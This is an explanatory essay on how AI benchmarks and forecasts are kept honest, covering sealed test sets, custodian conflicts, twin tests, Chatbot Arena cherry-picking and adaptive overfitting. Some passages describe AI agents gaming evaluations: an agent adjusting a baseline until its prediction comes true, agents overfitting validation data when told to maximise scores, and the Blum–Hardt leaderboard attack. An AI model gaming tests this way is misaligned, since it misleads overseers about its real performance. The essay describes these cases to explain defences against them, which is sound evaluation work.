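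These pairs were also a backtest, because their outcomes had already been published. At least one idea in each pair had appeared after GPT-4.1's stated cut-off, and the search tool returned only papers from before it, but the answers could still have leaked. Wen and colleagues therefore added 33 comparisons from a study that had never been online. As in CASP, the answers existed but were unpublished. The model got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. Each comparison was between a new idea and its baseline, so a rule that always picks the baseline would also do well if most new ideas fail. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models for the same kind of task, but it also takes its outcomes from published papers.

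Replication markets come closer to real forecasting. Researchers trade shares that pay out if a new study reproduces a published finding, and the organisers treat the final price as the probability that it will. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined four projects covering 103 findings, about half of which replicated. The final price was on the correct side of 50% for 73% of the findings, although traders could not look up the results. A survey of researchers' beliefs was almost as informative. Part of this skill may be quite simple, since the p-value in the original paper also helped predict whether a finding would replicate.

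### What can still go wrong

A forecast cannot be scored until the event it predicts has happened. On ForecastBench, for example, a new entry takes 50 days to reach the main ranking. When the forecast is about research, somebody also has to do the experiment. The 35 ideas in the unpublished study that Wen and colleagues used took an average of 103 hours each to implement and test, or about 3,600 hours in total.

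A forecast of what will happen if a government adopts a policy can't be scored unless the government adopts it. Even then, a correct forecast doesn't show that the policy caused the outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes an attempt to avoid these problems by using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and observe what difference it makes. But skill at predicting a game may not carry over to real policies.

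A trusted person is still needed after the event to decide what happened. Metaculus cancelled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring contest. Paleka and colleagues note repeated mistakes and disputes over outcomes on Polymarket, where people bet real money. In an earlier project, some of them used an AI search tool to settle questions and found that it got 1% to 5% wrong. If 2% of the recorded outcomes are wrong, a forecaster who is certain that something will happen gets the best expected score by saying 98%. Naming in advance the data source and a person to settle disputes would prevent many of these problems.

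A forecaster may also be able to bring about the predicted result. Manifold, a prediction platform, has questions such as "Will I go to the gym today?", where the person asking has an advantage because they control the outcome. Research has the same problem when the forecaster runs the experiment. An AI agent could predict that its method will beat a baseline by five points, then adjust the baseline until it does. The forecast would still have been made before the result existed. To prevent this, someone else should run the experiment from instructions fixed at the same time as the forecast.

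## Sealed test sets and who holds them

Nobody has to guard the answer to a forecast of a future event, but most tests of AI systems use questions with known answers. A custodian then has to prevent contamination, which occurs when test questions or answers reach a model through its training data or through a search during the test. The difficulty of preventing it depends mostly on who has to see the questions to run the test.

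### Grades of secrecy

The simplest arrangement is to publish the questions and withhold the answers. The Fragile Families Challenge did this for half of its families, and it worked because competitors could not look up which families had lost their homes. It works badly for school arithmetic or labelling photographs, because entrants can work out the answers themselves. Publishing the answers as well removes even this protection. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* notes that solutions to its public puzzles are on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and that many leading language models have trained on GitHub data.

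In a semi-private test, the custodian doesn't publish the questions but sends them to each model through an API, which lets outside users reach a model on its developer's servers. Companies rarely hand over their best models, so this is usually the only way to test them, but it means the developer's servers receive every question. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, requires every company whose models it tests to agree to keep no data. Outsiders can't check that a company has deleted the questions, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges some risk that they will leak.

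In a fully private test, entrants hand over their software, which runs on computers they do not control. ARC Prize held its 2025 contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. During the contest, teams could see their scores on a semi-private set of 120 puzzles. Under the rules (ARC Prize, 2025), they would learn their scores on another 120, fully private puzzles only once, after entries had closed, so they could not use repeated scores to tune their software to those puzzles. They also had to publish their code before receiving the private scores. Most leading commercial systems are excluded from fully private tests because the companies that own them won't hand over their models.

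A custodian can also replace the questions regularly, so that each set has to stay secret for only one round. CASP does this every two years with new proteins. First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics, released its second batch of ten problems in 2026. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven basically right. With so few questions, six correct answers are compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%. Changes in difficulty also complicate comparisons between rounds, as they do in CASP.

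### The public and private games of ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 short turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the aim. The foundation tried each game on ten people and kept it only if at least two finished it at the first attempt. For each level an AI system completes, the score compares its number of moves with a human baseline. If the baseline is 10 moves and the system takes 100, it gets (10/100)², or 1%, on that level. The best model at the release in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% overall.

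The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and reserves another 55 for its contest, which it shows only to a very small number of partners. It never reports scores on the public games on its official leaderboard, because those games are easier than the private ones and it can't tell whether a developer has prepared for them. To show that a high public score can mean little, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human players' moves.

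The private games also use many mechanics that the public ones lack. The foundation chose this design after its experience with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whose private puzzles closely resembled the public ones. A developer could have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train it on the correct solutions. The model would then need much less reasoning to solve the private puzzles, even if none had leaked.

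The foundation believes that this happened, whether by design or by accident. It cites the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which called one colour "Green (3)" and another "Magenta (6)". The ARC data files use those numbers for the two colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither the numbering nor the name of the test. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material. But it could have learned the numbering from the public files alone, so the example doesn't show that training on invented puzzles raised its score.

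The foundation also tested whether preparing for a few games helps with others. It hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context and submits its answers. The foundation then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. In another game, it scored 0% with or without one.

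The foundation concludes that performance on games the designers have seen does not carry over to unseen ones. That seems too strong, because the game with the 97.1% score was not one of the three. On this evidence, a harness can help a lot with some unfamiliar games and not at all with others. A designer who tested the harness only on the games used for tuning could not tell which new games it would help with.

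The official leaderboard described in the paper gives every model the same short prompt, with no tools or harness. A separate community leaderboard accepts scores reported by developers, which the foundation does not normally verify. The choice of harness can greatly affect a model's score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with one harness in September 2026 (Willison, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*), but much less with another.

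Private games that differ from the public ones are harder to prepare for, but outsiders then can't use the public games to judge what the private ones measure. The private sets are also small. For 55 games, Hoeffding's inequality, which also applies to partial scores between 0 and 1, gives a margin of about 18 percentage points at 95% confidence. This is precise enough to distinguish a model that scores 0.5% from one that scores 60%, but not to detect small differences.

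### Who could see FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred mathematics problems written by experts for the research organisation Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and a computer can check the final answer. Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems unpublished, but a company whose models are tested on FrontierMath can see many of them.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the benchmark's problems. It received all 300 problem statements, and the solutions to all but a planned holdout of 50. Epoch AI may test any developer's models and publish the results, but it may not share the problems or answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI can therefore study problems that its competitors can't see.

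Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its model o3 that December. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who was paying. Epoch AI accepts that it should have told them more, since the contract allowed it to say that an AI company was the sponsor.

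Epoch AI was still finalising the holdout after OpenAI announced o3's score, so the holdout could not have served as a check on that score. OpenAI had run the evaluation without Epoch AI. Epoch AI later got different results, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists several possible reasons. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more compute, and it had tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290.

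OpenAI later funded an extension, Tier 4, which contains the hardest problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, by the time of that model's release, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 unpublished problems in the original set (Tiers 1–3) and the solutions to 237 of them. OpenAI also had 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, with solutions. Epoch AI held back the other 53 solutions in Tiers 1–3, and both the statements and the solutions of the other 20 problems in Tier 4.

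Withholding only the solution gives weaker protection, because a company with the problem statement could pay mathematicians to solve it or train its model on the relevant topics. There is no evidence that OpenAI did either. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. A company could also benefit from the problems by using them as a validation set, but OpenAI has denied using them to guide the development of o3.

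Even the 20 problems withheld from OpenAI pass through its servers when Epoch AI tests an OpenAI model through the API. A custodian can avoid the developer's servers if the model's weights are public. Epoch AI did this with DeepSeek-V3.2 by testing it on another company's computers. But so many requests failed that Epoch AI finished only a random sample of 100 problems in Tiers 1–3, which made the score less precise.

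Parts of an answer may also have been public all along. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint and so had thought the problem was harder than it was. Epoch AI permits such searches.

### Mistakes that outsiders could not find

When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, about six times the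 original estimate, by correcting 135 of the original 350 and removing 12.

Of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, 128 had errors. If all of these had caused the checker to reject a correct answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 57%. Some of the errors were probably less damaging, but anyone who used the old scores to judge how much mathematics AI still couldn't do would have underestimated the models. Comparisons between models were much less affected, since every model faced the same faulty problems. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the correction raised scores for all models and left the rankings similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

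Secrecy probably helped the errors in FrontierMath last, because very few people could see both the problems and the solutions, whereas anyone who uses a public test can report a mistake. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, another LessWrong post, describes how an outsider noticed a nonsensical formula in the first of the few published problems. The problem's author confirmed the mistake. However, nobody seems to have reported it earlier, so publishing a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it.

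Models can also help find mistakes. In January 2026, Epoch AI discovered that it had misstated another public example, and that several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written. A custodian could look for problems on which several strong models give the same answer but the answer key differs. Corrections from this check alone would nearly always raise scores, because it would miss problems on which a model's wrong answer matched a wrong key. A fair audit would also include a random sample of the answers marked correct.

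Errors in an answer key can also expose contamination. If a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answers as an unpublished key, the key has probably leaked into its training data, unless the questions invite those particular mistakes.

Some test sets do not need to be kept secret. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch AI states each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. There is no answer key to leak or get wrong, and the problems can be public, so outsiders can check whether each Lean statement expresses the problem that Erdős posed. This works only where a machine can verify a solution without a known one to compare it with, and most empirical questions do not meet that condition.

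### Twin tests

Researchers can check whether a model has memorised a public test by writing a new set of questions of the same kind and difficulty. The best-known example is GSM1k, from 2024, which was modelled on GSM8k, a collection of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021 with a test set of 1,319. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Hugh Zhang and colleagues had people write about 1,200 new problems without help from language models. They matched the new problems to the old ones on features such as the number of steps and the size of the answer. People shown one new problem mixed with four old ones picked out the new one about 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

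Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems. Chance alone is unlikely to explain an 8-point drop, because for a model that gets about 70% right, the sampling error in the difference between two tests of this size is about 3.6 points either way. The drop tended to be larger for models more likely to reproduce the text of the old problems, which suggests partial memorisation. Most of the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

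The main difficulty is making the twin test exactly as hard as the public original. A reference model that can't have seen the original, for instance because it predates the test, helps correct for any difference in difficulty. Suppose the suspect model scores 8 points lower on the twin and the reference model scores 3 points lower. Then the new questions are probably about 3 points harder, and memory of the original accounts for the other 5 points.

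A more recent comparison of this kind uses FrontierMath, because OpenAI had the solutions to only some of its problems. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, also showed no sign of an advantage in Tier 4 on problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems it solved were among the 20 that OpenAI had not received.

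These results give no good reason to think that access helped OpenAI's models, but they can't rule out a moderate benefit. With only 53 withheld solutions, the 95% interval for the 10-point gap in Tiers 1–3 runs from about −5 to 25 points. An advantage would have to be about 21 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. The tests also predate the correction, so errors in the answer key add noise to both sides of the comparison.

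OpenAI tried a similar approach when it released *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). ExploitBench measures how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI was concerned that its models might already have encountered the older flaws. It therefore built a new version using flaws from the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra still did substantially better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes it less likely that Astra's lead came from memorizing old flaws. However, OpenAI built the new test, ran it and reported the result without an outside custodian.

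A twin test can reveal that a model has memorised particular questions, but it can miss narrow training on the same kind of question. A model that has trained on millions of invented school arithmetic problems will do well on both GSM8k and GSM1k, just as training on invented puzzles would have helped with the private sets of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Detecting this kind of training requires a new test that differs from the old one, but a lower score might then mean only that the new test is harder.

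### When the custodian has something to gain

A custodian chooses the questions, how to run each model and which results to publish, and it may depend financially on the companies it tests. OpenAI paid Epoch AI for the problems, and xAI gave it money and computing credits to evaluate xAI's model Grok 4. Epoch AI says it signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes every result, however the model performs.

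Even routine decisions can affect such a score. On Tier 4, connection problems interrupted 8 of Grok 4's 48 attempts, and most of these interruptions would count as failures under the rules. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. If it had solved the eight interrupted problems as well, it would have scored 19%. Epoch AI published both the rule and the number of interruptions, so readers can see how much the decision might matter. A custodian that reported only the score could use such a decision to favour a sponsor or penalise a rival without readers knowing.

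Early access puts a different pressure on the custodian of a test set. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 before its release, which let it publish promptly. A company that dislikes the result can refuse such access next time, and a custodian that depends on public attention has reason to avoid that. Promising before the test to publish every result leaves the custodian less room to please the company. Registering each evaluation before it begins would help even more, for the same reason that a registry of sealed predictions should list the unopened ones. When Willison reported Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, he noted that Claude Fable 5 had no published score. There may be an innocent reason, but without a register readers can't tell whether the model was never tested or its result was kept private.

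A custodian may have a non-financial interest in the results. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that current models fall well short of general intelligence, and it also decides which kinds of help to exclude from the official scores. Its case against handcrafted harnesses is reasonable, but excluding them lowers the scores, which favours its own view. Publishing the policy and the prompt lets others challenge that choice. The foundation counts a score as verified only if it has run the model on its hidden tasks itself, which guards against selective reporting by developers but gives the foundation more power.

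Several arrangements limit the power of whoever holds a sealed test set. Epoch AI has promised to disclose who funds its benchmarks and who can see the data, and to tell contributors before they take part. A benchmark could also separate its funder from the people who choose the questions and score the answers, as CASP separates assessors from competitors. *ClawProBench* (Xiao, 2026) fixes a holdout of 68 office tasks with a published hash, and proposes labels that record who has been exposed to the tasks and when each one is retired. The hash stops the custodian from quietly replacing tasks after seeing which models fail them, though Xiao does not claim that the scheme removes the risk of contamination. If the custodian finds a genuine error, it can publish a new version with a new hash and keep the old scores visible. Somebody other than the custodian and its sponsor still needs to read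 the questions, because a hash can't show whether they are any good.

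## How repeated scoring uses up a test set

A sealed test set can leak even if nobody outside sees a question, because every score reveals some information about the hidden answers. Someone who collects many scores can report only the luckiest one. They can also use early scores to design later submissions. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it can do far more damage.

### Picking the best of many

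Suppose 100 systems each have a true accuracy of 60% and make their mistakes independently, and a custodian tests them all on the same 400 questions. The standard error of each score is

√( 0.6 × 0.4 / 400 ),

or about 2.45 points. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2.5 standard errors above the middle. The winner will therefore score about 66%, which is 6 points better than it really is, although nobody has cheated. On new questions it would fall back to about 60%.

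This bias grows slowly with the number of systems. It is about 3.8 points for the best of 10 and 7.9 for the best of 1,000. If anyone knows how many systems took the test, they can allow for it. For k systems that were all complete before the test began, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

that covers all of them at once with confidence 1 − δ. With 400 questions and 95% confidence, the margin is 6.8 points for one system and 10.2 for 100. About 900 questions would bring it back to 6.8. Choosing from a fixed list is therefore fairly cheap, but the correction needs k, and leaderboards do not always disclose it.

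### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. On this scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes that aren't ties.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and published only the best version's score. By the paper's count, Meta tested 27 private versions between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. The paper found none from academic laboratories. The leaderboard did not show readers how many versions a company had tested.

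Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names to see how much luck could contribute. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The site's operators disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the error ranges of the two identical copies overlap, so the 17-point difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose between the copies will publish the higher score, 1,069.

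The size of the effect depends on how noisy each score is. The 95% intervals for the two copies extended about 21 points each way, which implies a standard error of nearly 11 points. The best of 27 identical models measured this imprecisely would score about 21 points too high. In LMArena's own simulation, the bias is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The two figures are compatible because more votes make each score less noisy.

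Singh and colleagues also published a simulation with much larger effects, but they describe it inconsistently. In a summary box, they report that testing 10 versions gains about 100 points, while in the main text they report that testing 20 gains about 50. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that defends the arena, objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions. The note argues that helping a company find a version that really is better is part of a benchmark's job.

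This is a good objection to the 100-point figure, but "better" here means better at winning votes on this site, which may not carry over to other uses. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data from the arena, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replies that the experiment can't show how much any company gained on the leaderboard, because ArenaHard has only 500 requests and uses an AI judge instead of human voters.

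LMArena's best argument is that the arena keeps collecting votes, so the bias from luck in a model's early score fades. If a score averages 3,000 votes from before the selection with 2,000 from after it, three-fifths of the bias remains, whereas none remains if the score uses only the new votes. If a developer tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena plans to label the model's score "provisional" until the model has 2,000 fresh votes.

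Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every private score and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Several of them disclose that they work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena. But Willison, who has no such stake, was also disappointed that the operators' first reply did not address the cherry-picking. He added that seeing the unpublished scores would help outsiders judge how good a company is at building models.

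### Turning scores into answers

A company that picks its best-scoring version benefits from chance differences between the versions' scores. An adaptive competitor can go further and use earlier scores to design submissions that score well by chance. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that does this without any knowledge of the subject.

On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the attacker submits 500 sets of random answers and learns the score of each. Each set gets roughly 500 questions right, with an average difference from 500 of about 12.6 in either direction. If a set scores below 500, the attacker reverses all its answers, which puts it equally far above. The 500 sets now average 512.6 right answers, so each has a 51.26% chance of being right on any particular question.

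The attacker then takes a majority vote on every question. On average, about 256 of the 500 sets are right, with a standard deviation of about 11. The majority is right whenever more than 250 sets are, which happens about 71% of the time. The combined answers therefore score about 71%. For k random submissions on n questions, the expected score is approximately

Φ( √( 2k / πn ) ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Blum and Hardt's own version throws away the sets that score below half instead of reversing them, which would give about 66% here.

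The attacker has still learned nothing about the subject and would get 50% on new questions. The best single set among the 500 would have scored only about 55%, so most of the gain comes from combining them. Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed list does not apply to the combined set, because the combined answers depend on the scores. For 501 sets fixed in advance, the inequality would give a margin of 7 points, but the combined set's score is 21 points too high.

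The score depends heavily on the size of the test. On 1,000 questions, 50 submissions would raise the score to only about 57%, but on 100 questions, 500 submissions would raise it to about 96%.

Blum and Hardt tried the attack on a simulated contest modelled on those run by the data-science platform Kaggle. The leaderboard used 4,000 hidden labels, with another 8,000 kept as an independent check. The attacker's score on the 4,000 rose with the number of submissions, while accuracy on the 8,000 stayed at about half. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, but Blum and Hardt prove that the attack would still work with much coarser rounding, in steps of about 1.6 percentage points.

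Kaggle also limits how often a team can submit, which slows people down and would slow an AI agent too. Without a limit, an agent could send 500 random submissions in minutes.

### Three ways to say less

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, tells competitors only about real improvements. For each submission, the algorithm does the following:

1. Score the submission on the hidden answers.
2. If the score beats the competitor's best so far by more than a set step, record it as the new best, rounded to a multiple of the step.
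3. Report the best score so far, whether or not it has changed.

A submission that does slightly better or worse than the last one now gets the same reply, so the attacker can't tell which random sets were lucky. In a version that needs no tuning, the step is one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the current best. For random answers to 1,000 questions, this step is about 2.2 points. An attacker who sends 500 random sets would usually see only one or two improvements, too few to combine into anything useful.

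In the simulated contest, the Ladder's error was no larger than chance alone would produce for the best of that many random sets. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. That contest had shown little overfitting, so the result is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, but it doesn't show that the contest needed the Ladder.

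The Ladder's worst-case error is proportional to the cube root of ln(kn)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions. Even a huge number of submissions adds little to the error, because k appears only inside the logarithm. But halving the error takes roughly eight times as many questions, compared with four times for a test that is used once.

The guarantee also assumes that each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls. An operator who runs many agents and pools their scores would create the same problem. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small.

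The Ladder works for contests, where only the best score matters. Analysts often want answers to many different questions about the same data. For them, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a reusable holdout. The analyst can study the training set freely but reaches the holdout only through an algorithm:

1. The analyst asks for the average of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as a model's accuracy.
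2. The algorithm computes this average on the training set and on the holdout.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 1 point, it returns the training figure.
4. Otherwise, it returns the holdout figure with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold. An analyst who has not overfitted learns only that the training figure was about right, while one who has overfitted gets a correction. The noise keeps any one holdout item from having much effect on that correction. This property, called differential privacy, was developed to protect personal data but also protects the test's answers.

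Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted ones grows more slowly than the square of that size. But the constants in the proof are very large. For 500 questions, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires a holdout of about 6.5 million items to allow for one overfitted question. The algorithm may work well with far fewer items, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

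Modern neural networks pose another difficulty because they often fit their training data almost perfectly. For nearly every question about accuracy, the gap between training and test accuracy would then exceed the threshold, and these questions would use up the budget. The theorem holds whichever estimate the algorithm starts from, so an analyst could avoid this by replacing training accuracy with accuracy on a separate validation set.

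Bertran and colleagues' version of the ladder reduces the reply to a single bit, so an agent that submits a model learns only whether the model beat the previous best. This makes it possible to count how many models the test could have led the agent to choose.

Suppose an agent may make 50 submissions. The first always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. The custodian's replies up to the seventh improvement depend only on which later submissions were the other six, and there are at most 49-choose-6, or about 14 million, possible patterns. With the training data and any random choices held fixed, each pattern leads to one model. The seventh model must therefore be one of 14 million that were, in effect, fixed in advance. In general, after the j-th improvement in T submissions, the margin is

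ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n ), where N is (T − 1)-choose-(j − 1).

Bertran and colleagues calculate the margin for 5,000 items and 95% confidence overall, dividing the 5% chance of error equally among seven improvements, so that δ is 0.05/7. The margin is 2.4 points for the first improvement, when the number of possible models, N, is 1, and 4.7 points for the seventh, when N is 14 million. The margin only about doubles because N, like δ, is inside a logarithm.

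The same formula shows how large a test set needs to be. Keeping the seventh margin below 5 points takes about 4,400 items, compared with about 740 for a method that uses the test once. With 1,000 items, the seventh margin would be 10.5 points. Running several agents need not widen the margin much, provided they don't share results. If 20 agents each have their own ladder on the same 5,000 items and someone picks the best final model, the margin grows only from 4.7 to 5.0 points.

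Bertran and colleagues tested whether one bit of feedback per submission is enough to guide research. They used agents built on Claude Opus, which developed models for eight tasks, including classifying images, modelling language and predicting which answers people prefer. Agents that received one bit did as well as agents that received full scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. On the five classification tasks, the validation score differed from accuracy on a separate holdout by at most 1.9 points, within the guaranteed margins.

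There were only three runs of each kind per task, so a small loss in performance could have gone unnoticed. The tasks were also familiar ones, such as ImageNet and CIFAR-10, for which a language model has already learned many good recipes. An agent working on an unfamiliar problem might benefit more from knowing how large an improvement was. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity also weakens the guarantee, because a model that memorised test items during training would have information that the count of replies leaves out.

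### What happened to ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Machine learning's most popular tests would have become useless years ago if the worst case were typical. In ImageNet, a program sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and in CIFAR-10 it sorts small images into ten. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), after researchers had tuned their programs on the same test images for almost a decade.

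They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and gave paid workers nearly the same labelling instructions. Every program did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. With 10,000 new ImageNet photographs, sampling error accounts for only about 1 point.

If overfitting had caused these drops, the newest programs should have dropped the most, because they had gone through the most rounds of tuning on the old images. Instead, they dropped less than the older ones. On CIFAR-10, the best program fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one of the oldest fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. The ranking of the programs hardly changed.

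Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder. To check, they made three versions of the new ImageNet set, which differed in how often workers had agreed that a photograph belonged to its class. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the version closest to the original and by 3.2 on an easier one, and rose by 2.1 on the easiest. Seemingly minor choices about which correctly labelled photographs to include moved scores by about 14 points, more than enough to explain the drop.

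The study can't rule out that reusing the test sets inflated all the scores by a similar amount, because this kind of overfitting wouldn't change the ranking. Detecting it would require a second test set drawn at random from the original pool, and Recht and colleagues knew of none for either dataset. But the results are strong evidence that a decade of gains on these tests reflected real progress.

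### What happened on Kaggle

Kaggle contests split their hidden test data into two sets. One is used for a public leaderboard during the contest, and the other decides the final ranking on a private leaderboard. Bertran and colleagues report that Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared the two rankings in more than 100 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes one exception, a contest on detecting the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, with nearly 2,000 participants. One team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. The team said that it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise the score. Finishing eighth still shows that the team's method was good, but its public lead came partly from tuning to the leaderboard.

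*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of Kaggle's first 15 years, identifies the contests with the largest gaps between public and private scores. *MLE-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents on past Kaggle contests, compares the agents' scores with the private leaderboard because human entries had sometimes overfitted to the public one.

### Why ordinary research does less damage

The attack works because its submissions are designed to extract information. A researcher who wants a good program submits only programs trained on the training data. The scores then affect a few broad choices, such as the type of network and how fast it learns, which leave little room for fitting individual test items. Bertran and colleagues found that a fresh agent could usually match a result after reading a description only 32 tokens, or word fragments, long.

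Researchers may also be using the Ladder without knowing it. Blum and Hardt suggest that checking only whether a new version clearly beats the old one amounts to running the algorithm. The agents that did equally well with one bit of feedback fit this idea, since they evidently did not need detailed scores.

Another explanation, which Bertran and colleagues credit to Mania and colleagues (2019), is that competing programs make many of the same mistakes. A lucky choice of questions then raises all the scores together and gives no program much of an advantage over the others. If the scores of the 100 systems with 60% accuracy had a correlation of 0.75, the best score would be about 3 points too high instead of 6.

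Tests with many possible answers are also harder to exploit. Bertran and colleagues cite work by Feldman and colleagues (2019) showing that the bias from reusing a test can shrink as the number of classes grows. A random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but only once in 1,000 times on ImageNet, so random submissions reveal much less. These explanations are compatible. Recht and colleagues say they see little reason in their data to prefer the Ladder explanation over the idea that researchers try only a limited range of models.

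### When the reassurance fails

None of these explanations helps if an agent can access the evaluation data and has a reason to exploit it. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 recorded models scored more than 10% higher on the validation set than on the holdout.

Automated tuning can cause a milder version of the problem without any such instruction. Bertran and colleagues describe a large reanalysis by Schneider and colleagues (2025), which found that automatic searches for the best settings often overfit. The overfitting was usually slight, but the searches sometimes chose settings that did worse on new data than the defaults.

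Even a small bias can change which program ranks first when scores are close. In the photo contest, Blum and Hardt used the private data to compare the leader of the public ranking with each of the next nine submissions. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only two of the nine differed significantly from the leader. Reusing a test may therefore have little effect on a claim that programs have improved by 10 points over a decade, yet make it impossible to say which of two programs with similar scores is better.

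The reassuring evidence also comes mostly from large test sets. The agents in Bertran and colleagues' experiments showed no overfitting over up to several hundred rounds with full scores, but the validation sets had at least 5,000 items. With 100 items, the one-bit ladder's guaranteed margin after seven improvements in 50 submissions would be about 33 points, which is too wide to be useful.

The private test set for the first version of the ARC puzzles had only 100 tasks, and four contests between 2020 and 2024 used them to give competitors interim scores. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) estimates that competitors received about 10,000 scores on these tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) warns that teams could infer features of the hidden tasks by watching how each change to their software affected their score. Solving one more of the 100 tasks adds a full percentage point, so the effect of a change is easy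 to see.

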